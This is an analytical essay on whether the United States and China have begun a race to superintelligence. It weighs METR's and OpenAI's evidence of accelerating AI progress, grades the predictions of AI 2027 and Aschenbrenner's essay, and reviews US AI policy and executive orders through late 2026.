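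### How strong is the evidence from Anthropic?

METR's estimate of a doubling is rough. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so they suit AI better than much real work does.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was still free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full access might not settle the question.

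At least some of the acceleration may have a simpler explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong that began in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) responded to METR's report by comparing the companies' histories. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. It trained these models to work through problems at length by rewarding them for good answers, a method called reinforcement learning. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025, perhaps because it was getting the same one-off gain a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with the first jump, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

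Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, but only on three of its four measures. The fourth is an index built from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of task. A new training method can therefore speed up progress in the areas where companies apply it, without AI speeding up AI research.

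METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. The dispute is over what was keeping progress fast by October 2026, and Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its stock-market launch, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That statement could give a government a reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously without trusting any outside forecaster.

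### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The other evidence for early dates comes from OpenAI. Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The second stage includes reinforcement learning, which trains the model to solve problems and follow instructions.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early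 as 2027.

The break in the trend is large, but OpenAI may have been catching up. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In about March 2026, OpenAI finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. If catching up explains the break, loss should soon fall more slowly again, but if AI-driven research explains it, the fast decline could continue or steepen. A few more models would help distinguish these explanations.

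Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss. They had capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point about this second stage of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for limits on AI development.

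The mismatch can also run in the other direction. OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026, but two broad indexes of capability stayed on theirs. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation from 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. If so, better next-word prediction may improve a finished model less than the loss curve suggests. Testing finished models is also difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

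Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that OpenAI's published losses give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki published them because shared safety measures seemed more urgent. But officials in Beijing can read the figures too, and an official who takes the steep line at face value will conclude that an American company is pulling away.

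### Fast models and slow institutions

AI could improve quickly in the laboratory and still change the rest of the world slowly, because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can use it well. Much of their work is also hard to check quickly.

Data from inside the AI companies give this argument some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares popular extrapolations of the length of task AI can complete with what OpenAI and Google recorded in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's tasks also lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

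Patel has heard a similar complaint from readers, one of whom uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel (2026) concedes much of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, having long argued that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. Ordinary office work could therefore remain largely human while AI research speeds up.

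Slow adoption by institutions could delay a race in two ways. Officials who see little change in offices and factories may dismiss reports from the laboratories and enter the race late. Slow adoption would also weaken the reason to race, since a rival would have time to respond while the leader was still learning to use superintelligence. Neither effect is certain, because a government might want superintelligence for cyberattacks or weapons design, which a small group could do without waiting for the rest of the economy.

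### How early would a government act?

Suppose a government looks ahead a fixed number of years, H, and starts to race once the chance of superintelligence within that time reaches some threshold. Suppose also that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already. If the median forecast is M years away, the chance that we are still waiting halves every M years. The chance of arrival within H years is therefore:

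1 − 2^(−H/M)

The table applies this to three of the forecasts, counting from the end of 2026 and looking five years ahead. It treats each milestone as superintelligence and Patel's "by 2030" as a median.

| Forecast | Years to the median | Chance in any one year | Chance within five years | Race if the threshold is 10%? | Race if it is 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2047 | 21 | 3% | 15% | Yes | No |
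| Erdil, 2040 | 14 | 5% | 22% | Yes | No |
| Patel, 2030 | 4 | 16% | 58% | Yes | Yes |

A government that acts at a 10% chance would race whichever of these forecasters it believed, while one that waits for a 25% chance would race only if it believed Patel. So two governments could accept the same forecast and still start years apart because one tolerates more risk.

The formula can also be used to calculate how far away the median can be when a race begins. With a five-year horizon, the median can be about 33 years away if the threshold is 10%, and about 12 years away if it is 25%. Doubling the horizon to ten years doubles both figures. A race could therefore start decades before most forecasters expect superintelligence, even if nobody in government is unusually optimistic about the technology.

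If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the median stays the same number of years away for as long as nothing arrives. Passing time alone therefore never pushes a government over its threshold, but news can. A government that moved from Erdil's 2040 to Patel's 2030 would raise its estimate of the chance of arrival within five years from 22% to 58%, and people have changed their minds that much in a few months. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved sharply between August and November, largely because of one report about one company.

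The calculation covers one government at a time, and a race begins only once both have acted. But the slower government might lower its threshold for acting when it sees the other start, especially if it thinks coming second would be disastrous.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

The constant-chance curve is an assumption, and real forecasts don't follow it closely. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives this century, while a constant-chance curve with their median of 2050 would give 31%. Allowing for the one-in-five chance of no AGI before 2100 lowers their 2039 figure to 20%. Spreading that over 13 years at a constant rate gives about 8% for the first five years, so a government with a 10% threshold would hold back.

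For Erdil, by contrast, the curve is too low. It gives about a 9% chance in the two years before 2029, less than half of the 20% Erdil gives for an intelligence explosion. Erdil seems to think that AI will either take off very soon or take much longer, which a single median doesn't show. If the chance of superintelligence is 20% by 2029, it needs to rise only another five percentage points in the following three years to reach the stricter threshold.

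None of the three milestones is quite superintelligence. A machine that beats most professionals, or even equals the best expert in every field, isn't necessarily far more capable than all of them. If superintelligence arrives two years after the panel's AGI, the five-year chance based on the superforecasters' date falls from 15% to about 9%, again just below the lower threshold. The chance would stay close to 15% if an intelligence explosion closed the gap in weeks.

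A government that sees a high chance of superintelligence might still negotiate, strengthen its defences, or try to slow its rival down instead of racing. The model doesn't account for whether officials think they could control what they built, or how much they expect to gain from building it first.

Governments also don't necessarily share forecasters' views. Officials may never have seen these numbers, or may dismiss them as science fiction. Officials who put the chance of superintelligence within five years at 1% would not start racing at either threshold, even if every forecaster in the table had moved their forecast to 2027.

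## Which forecasts predicted an early race, and how have they held up?

Most forecasts of advanced AI cover only the technology. A few also predict when governments will step in, and some of those dates had passed by December 2026. The best-known examples are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, and the scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic also published two scenarios for 2028, though the company dislikes the word "race".

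So far, these forecasts have been more accurate about what AI companies would build than about what governments would do in response. Their biggest miss was predicting that China's leaders would start a national push for AGI in mid-2026.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

In his own summary of the essay, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner predicts that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He expects the race to AGI to intensify. He argues that the survival of the free world is at stake, because superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage and China is still competing for it. He also argues that no start-up can handle such a technology, and concludes that the US government "will wake from its slumber" and run the last stage itself, in secret.

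The argument depends mostly on the last step. If no start-up can handle superintelligence, a government has a good reason to step in, but that isn't evidence that one will do so by 2028. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, and his essay doesn't always distinguish the recommendation from the prediction.

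According to the same review, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today, and the private data-centre project Stargate had commitments of roughly that size. If companies can already spend that much, a government project might add secrecy and control without adding much money, so outsiders watching only the federal budget could miss it.

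Aschenbrenner also made a prediction with an earlier deadline. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that, without better security, America would leak "key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

### *AI 2027*

The most detailed story of how a race might start comes from Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*. They follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. These are the steps that lead to a race:

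- Early 2026: OpenBrain uses its own AI to make algorithmic progress 50% faster.
- Mid-2026: Hawks in the Chinese Communist Party warn that the race towards AGI can no longer be ignored. China's leader commits to a national push, companies start to share their research, and more than 80% of new AI chips go to a protected zone at a nuclear power plant.
- Late 2026: The Pentagon quietly begins to contract directly with OpenBrain.
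- February 2027: China steals the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenBrain's best model. The US president orders cyberattacks in return, but decides not to nationalise the company.
- August 2027: AI now speeds up OpenBrain's research 25 times. The White House concentrates entirely on winning, and draws up plans to seize other American companies' data centres and to bomb Chinese ones.

In this scenario, China starts racing in mid-2026, at first towards AGI, and the US government has joined by August 2027 at the latest. US officials find it easy to dismiss AI that only doubles or triples the speed of research, and in May 2027 most of them still underestimate the pace, partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, only about half a year after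 the White House commits to the race.

The story in AI 2027 depends mostly on China's decision in mid-2026 to start a national AI programme. AI 2027 has separate research supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of takeoff, security and the goals that AI systems might have, but it explains the Chinese leader's change of mind in a few sentences. He distrusts software companies but gives in after hawks warn him. His decision supplies the concentrated computing power that makes a stolen model so useful to DeepCent, and the theft then helps to alarm Washington. China could steal a model without a national programme, but it would have less use for it.

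### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic wrote the policy paper *2028* (2026) to persuade Washington to act. The company expects "transformative" AI, which it compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by 2028. In the paper's first scenario, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, and curbed distillation, in which Chinese laboratories train their models on the outputs of American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the second, Washington has done none of this. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster across its economy and armed forces.

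The most important step in this argument is from an advantage in chips to a lasting lead. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and models, and that those models then help build their successors. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If the US advantage compounds, small differences in policy now could decide who leads in 2028.

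Neither scenario includes a crash programme by either government. Anthropic says "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, although it also hopes to avoid "a destabilizing neck-and-neck race" in 2028. But most of its proposals are meant to slow Chinese laboratories, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count as one sign of racing.

Anthropic and *AI 2027* disagree about how China will behave if it falls behind. Anthropic expects a large American lead to deter aggression and to give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. In *AI 2027*, falling behind drives China to centralise its research, steal a model and consider invading Taiwan. It also makes Beijing want an arms control treaty, which American diplomats turn down. Neither side offers much evidence, but if *AI 2027* is closer to the truth, policies intended to keep China from catching up could start the race.

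ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper. The first is that the decisive actions in the contest must be taken in the next two years because transformative AI will arrive within that time. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. The expected date is now 2028. A slip of a year or two is small for a forecast of this kind, but policymakers have now been told twice that they have only a year or two to act.

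### The predictions that have come due

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the project's own scenario, *AI 2027*. In August the project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% and checked the predictions for mid-2026. The table draws on both updates and on later events. Every row except the last comes from *AI 2027*.

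| Side | Prediction | Date given | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | Mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% | Not met |
| US companies | The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Met |
| US companies | The leading company can keep out top criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents | Not met |
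| US companies | AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | On METR's estimate for Anthropic, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario | Met, if METR is right |
| US government | The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading AI company | Late 2026 | OpenAI won a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025 | Met early |
| China | The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Mid-2026 | The gap was about seven months on a broad index of capability | Met |
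| China | China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power | Mid-2026 | The authors still find 12% reasonable, but lack good data | Cannot tell |
| China | The leadership commits fully to a push for AGI | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it | Not met |
| China | Companies pool their research, and over 80% of new chips go to one protected zone | Mid-2026 | The authors had heard of nothing like it by August | Not met |
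| China | China obtains key AGI breakthroughs from American laboratories (Aschenbrenner) | June 2025 to June 2026 | A successful theft might stay secret | Cannot tell |

The two missed predictions about Chinese policy matter most because the rest of the scenario depends on them. The forecasters admit that they aren't experts on China, and they think people there have probably become more aware of AGI, as people have everywhere. But they would probably have heard if the Party had merged the country's AI projects, and the lack of any sign also fits Chan's testimony in April. A secret decision is possible, though it would be hard to redirect four-fifths of a country's new AI chips without anyone noticing.

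The deadline is open to some argument. Alexander's summary has China waking up "around the same time" as the US government, in early 2027, while the full scenario puts it in mid-2026. By the summary's date, the prediction isn't due yet. It seems fairer to grade the full scenario because it is more specific.

The Pentagon contract came early, but it is weak evidence of a race. Militaries routinely buy software, and even in the scenario the contract changes little until the theft.

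On the leak Aschenbrenner predicted, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. Even if that is true, spies there may not have sent home anything important. Distillation isn't proof of a leak either, because a Chinese company can copy a model's behaviour from its answers without learning how its makers trained it.

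Aschenbrenner's main prediction, a government project by 2028, could still come true. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a scorecard on a personal website, found that most of the essay's claims about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026, but that most of its political recommendations hadn't been followed. The laboratories hadn't merged, Congress hadn't provided trillions of dollars, and the government hadn't used its emergency powers over industry to set up the project. It had also loosened export controls, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. These were recommendations, so the failure to follow them doesn't make the prediction wrong, but it leaves the government with a lot to do in two years.

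### How the authors have moved their dates

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about what Kokotajlo and colleagues believed. They added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think AGI will probably take longer. The scenario has a "superhuman coder" arriving in March 2027, while Lifland's median for one was 2030.

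Since then the dates have moved a long way in both directions:

- December 2025: A new model of AI progress put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, and quoted Kokotajlo's comment that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.
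- April 2026: Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" moved forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- August 2026: Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.
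- November 2026: Lifland and colleagues moved that milestone to 2027 after METR's report.

In its latest update, in November, the group said that one important part of its scenario had been too slow, less than a year after saying that the scenario had been too fast.

Some of this movement comes from the difficulty of measuring progress. The scenario scored worst on how much AI speeds up AI research, but one of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the size of the speed-up, not of how fast it was growing. The group had overestimated how useful AI was to researchers in early 2025, and correcting that starting point made progress appear to lag behind the forecast.

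### Does a new arrival date change when a race starts?

The revisions concern what AI can do. When the AI Futures Project reported in August that China hadn't woken up, it gave no new date for when it would. It also decided that its forecasts would now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government action to slow it down. One reader commented on the August update that they wished somebody would publish matching forecasts about policy. Those would be much more useful for predicting when a race will start.

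If we assume that governments respond to what AI can do, we can roughly adjust the scenario's dates for slower AI progress. In the scenario, which was published in April 2025, China makes its commitment about 15 months after publication and the White House becomes alarmed after 28 months. If AI progresses at 75% of the scenario's pace, China's commitment moves to December 2026 and the White House's alarm to May 2028. At 65% of the pace, the dates are March 2027 and November 2028. Slower AI progress could therefore explain China's inaction until about spring 2027, but not for much longer.

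The November update suggests that AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. If so, China's leaders have already seen the progress that was supposed to alarm them, or would have seen it if American companies had shown them. Slow technical progress would then no longer explain why the scenario's forecast about China hasn't held up as well as its forecast of the technology.

Governments may not respond to capability in this way, though. If the latest revised date for superintelligence, 2034, is treated as a median, the constant-chance formula used earlier for government decisions gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within five years of the end of 2025. That is high enough even for a government that waits for a 25% chance before it starts racing, so a delay in superintelligence from 2027 to 2034 need not delay the race.

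Even if superintelligence arrives earlier, a US-China race won't necessarily start earlier. If an intelligence explosion takes only a few months, one country could have superintelligence before the other's government has agreed on a budget for competing. Companies would have raced each other, and perhaps one government would have joined in, but there would have been no time for a race between the two governments.

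### Too much detail, and too much at stake?

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. One group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break, and another estimated the probability of a break for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability, which can't be right. *AI 2027* has the same problem on a larger scale. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has only a 26% chance of happening.

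Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that they describe one of many possible futures and that they chose details because claims about the future are often too vague to check. In a note, for example, they say they are "not at all confident" about how the Pentagon would pay OpenBrain and picked one method to be concrete. This defence is fair, because the official assessments contain too few dated claims about a race to fill in a table like the one above. The exact story is unlikely, but that matters less because a race could start without a theft, or with Washington moving first.

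Some forecasters also stand to gain from their predictions. Aschenbrenner runs an investment firm focused on AGI. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit if Washington cut off their chip supply and stopped them from copying its models. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* says the timing of Anthropic's paper was no coincidence.

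Anthropic can cite evidence from its rivals. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have named the shortage of chips as a main constraint and blamed export controls for it, though they too have an interest, because they want more chips. Self-interest doesn't explain Aschenbrenner's errors very well. An investor in AI has most reason to exaggerate how fast the technology will improve, but Dubach's scorecard shows that Aschenbrenner's claims about the pace of improvement held up best.

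The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit, but it also advocates policy. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, and early forecasts make a delay seem more urgent. Still, in December 2025 the group postponed its predicted dates by years, even though that weakened its case, and it has published its own forecasting errors.

### Could the forecasts help to cause a race?

A forecast that a rival will soon start racing may lead a government to start first. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence had circulated in Silicon Valley for years before Aschenbrenner's essay brought it into the mainstream in June 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made its proposal five months later. The timing doesn't prove that the essay influenced the Commission, but the essay made the proposal sound less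 strange.

*AI 2027* has reached people with more power than the Commission. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it, and the AI Futures Project notes that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. A reader in the White House could conclude from the scenario that China will steal America's best model unless the government takes charge of the laboratories. They could instead conclude that both countries will lose control of their AI if they race, as happens in one of its two endings.

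In its defence, *AI 2027* says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that it aimed for accuracy. It includes a second ending, in which the leading company slows down, to show a more hopeful outcome as well. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario from the same team, does recommend what governments should do. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo discusses how the United States and China could agree to slow down. Aschenbrenner can't make the same defence, because he openly called for a government project.

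Much less is known about how Chinese officials have reacted. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that mainstream coverage left out the superintelligence race between China and the United States. A cautious writer or editor might have cut it, or the authorities might have ordered the cut. The analysis warns against reading too much into a single case. An official order would suggest that someone senior considered the subject sensitive. But Chinese leaders could know about the forecast even without this coverage, since they don't depend on the mainstream press to learn what Americans predict about China.

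## Is the United States government already racing?

By December 2026, the US government had done little in public that was aimed at superintelligence. Its officials had called AI a race since the start of President Trump's second term, but a government can use that word without trying to build superintelligence. The government had removed regulations on American companies and promoted their products abroad, and from June 2026 it also took some control over which models they could release.

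### What the official texts require

These are the main official actions, with what each one commits the government to do:

- **January 2025.** In the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to review the Biden administration's AI rules and to write a plan for keeping America dominant in AI.
- **July 2025.** The resulting AI Action Plan was published under the title *Winning the Race*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the White House proposed in it to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres, discourage state AI laws and buy more AI, especially for the Pentagon.
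- **November 2025.** The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Department of Energy the job of combining government supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform for research.
- **December 2025.** With *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), the administration set out to challenge state AI laws in court.
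- **June 2026.** The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) asks companies to show the government their most advanced models about a month before release.
- **September 2026.** The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) made agencies replace the words "artificial intelligence".
- **October 2026.** Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI.

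These documents usually aim for dominance or leadership in AI generally. The Action Plan begins by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and the Genesis order refers to "a race for global technology dominance". Neither sets a goal of building AI far more capable than people. A government could dominate AI in the Action Plan's sense by selling the chips and models that most of the world uses.

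The Genesis Mission looks the most like a crash programme, but as written, its purpose is to use AI for science. Trump's order compares its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, and gives the Department of Energy 270 days to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The problems are in fields such as manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The department is to train models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. Some of this could help with an intelligence explosion if the department used the agents for AI research, and chip design is among the listed fields.

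The Super Intelligence Force has the most misleading name, because "super intelligence" was already the official term for AI of any kind when Trump described the force's purpose. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that he said it would make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He compared the technology to the Industrial Revolution and the internet, which changed economies over decades, rather than to the atomic bomb.

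The force's members and tasks also suggest that it is a coordinating committee. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other three officials Trump named are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and are to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. None of the four is from the Department of Energy, which runs the Genesis Mission. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it depends on the president's backing and on whatever powers its members already have.

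The new terminology could still become more specific. Stanciuc reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had 60 days from 29 September to draft a definition of "super intelligence" for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the existing legal definition. If Congress ever limited the term to systems far beyond human ability, official uses of it would again be useful evidence.

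### What officials mean by winning

The best evidence of the government's goal may be how its officials define winning. Transformer reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, told Americans they would have won once most countries used American chips, models and software instead of Chinese ones. That is a contest for market share, which has no fixed end and can be won without superintelligence.

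Some officials have also denied that AGI is imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". People who believe this are unlikely to put national resources into reaching superintelligence before China. But Krishnan made the remark before the sudden acceleration of autumn 2026, and he may have changed his mind since, as several forecasters did.

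The Biden administration seems to have taken the idea of a finish line more seriously. Transformer describes three ideas that became popular in Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate permanently. Axios wrote in January 2025 that every move by Biden's senior officials had been "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". The administration's main policy, restricting China's access to advanced chips, began in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

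The Biden and Trump administrations have each shown one of the behaviors that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect of a racing government. Biden's officials mostly tried to slow China, while Trump's have mostly removed rules at home. Biden's officials worried more about who would get AGI first but talked less about dominance, so counting how often official documents use the word "race" would be a poor way to judge how close the United States has come to starting one.

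### Selling chips to the rival

The US government's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China fits worst with a race to superintelligence. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers there, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which stayed off limits, but it was powerful enough to train advanced models. China's shortage of such chips is a main reason to expect its laboratories to lag.

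Sacks has defended selling American chips to China on strategic grounds. He argues that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own chips if they can buy American ones, and that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American hardware than for China to build an independent industry. Nvidia, which earns money from the sales, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

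This strategy could be sensible in a competition that lasts twenty years, but it makes little sense in a race that might end in three, because the buyers could use the chips at once, while the benefit of keeping China dependent would take years to appear. A government that expected superintelligence soon, and thought the first to build it would dominate, would have accepted the trade only if it valued a share of Nvidia's revenue very highly. The simpler explanation is that the officials who approved the sales didn't expect such a race.

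The administration's export policy also suggests that it doesn't see AI as a decisive weapon. On the day it published the Action Plan, it issued three orders, on exports, ideological bias and data centres. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders to Boost Industry* describes a new American AI Exports Program under the first of them. Governments don't normally set up programmes to export a decisive weapon. They might export last year's models while keeping the newest at home, but the Action Plan treated foreign sales as part of winning.

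### Money and computing power

The American money going into the most advanced AI is overwhelmingly private. Transformer puts the Pentagon's budget request for AI at about $800 million in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 request was roughly a seventh of the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. A modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project would cost about $100 billion a year. The Pentagon has asked for far more since 2024, including $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

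The government could be racing despite low public spending, by leaving the work to companies. American firms are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and the government helps them by approving projects faster and buying their products. The White House's Action Plan also proposes agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The government might therefore not need to build much if it decided to race.

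There is no sign that officials are steering this private spending towards superintelligence. Several companies have declared superintelligence as their goal, and government help makes it more likely that one of them will reach it. But the government also helps companies that sell chatbots and medical software. A general policy of helping the AI industry isn't a commitment to reaching superintelligence first, even if it has some of the same effects.

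The government has also lost AI expertise, which is weak evidence that it is not racing. Job cuts in 2025 removed many of the AI specialists whom the Biden administration had recruited, but a government can race without employing many researchers if companies employ them. Some hiring has also resumed. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the June 2026 order included a provision to recruit more people through a scheme called the US Tech Force, though these are cybersecurity specialists rather than AI specialists.

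The United States has no publicly known government-run programme to build superintelligence. A classified one could exist, and it would be easier to hide inside a company's data centres than at a new site. But it would need some of the world's best researchers and a large share of the newest chips, and investors, rival laboratories and journalists watch where those go.

### Control over the laboratories

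The government's behaviour changed most in June 2026, when Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order as expanding federal oversight of advanced AI. The order asks companies to give the government access to a model about 30 days before publishing it, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, though the arrangement is voluntary on paper.

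Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, Lawfare reported in October 2026. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a de facto licensing system, although the June order disclaims any intention to require licences.

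Anthropic, the leading American developer, lost 19 days of sales because of the Commerce Department's action, and a government that was racing would try not to hold up its own developers. So although such a government would want to control the laboratories, the action does not look like the beginning of a takeover. The withdrawal did nothing to speed up the development of Anthropic's next model, though it may have done little to slow it, since the company could presumably carry on with research.

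Secrecy would be a more worrying sign, but there is little of it so far. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. But the companies still publish research results and sell their models to the public.

At the end of September the administration went back to persuasion. Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and announced a voluntary accord under which, according to the Associated Press, the industry would effectively police itself. Six executives signed, including Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government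 had learned how much power it had over the laboratories but had not decided what to use it for. Within four months it had forced one company to withdraw its best models and then asked the whole industry to supervise itself.

### Has Washington sped up because of China?

Trump has said that China affected at least one decision about safety. Before signing the June order, he withdrew it, saying it "could have been a blocker" to America's AI lead over China. The signed order asks for much less time with each model than the earlier draft did. Trump also said he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, and companies had their own reasons to want a shorter wait, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to China.

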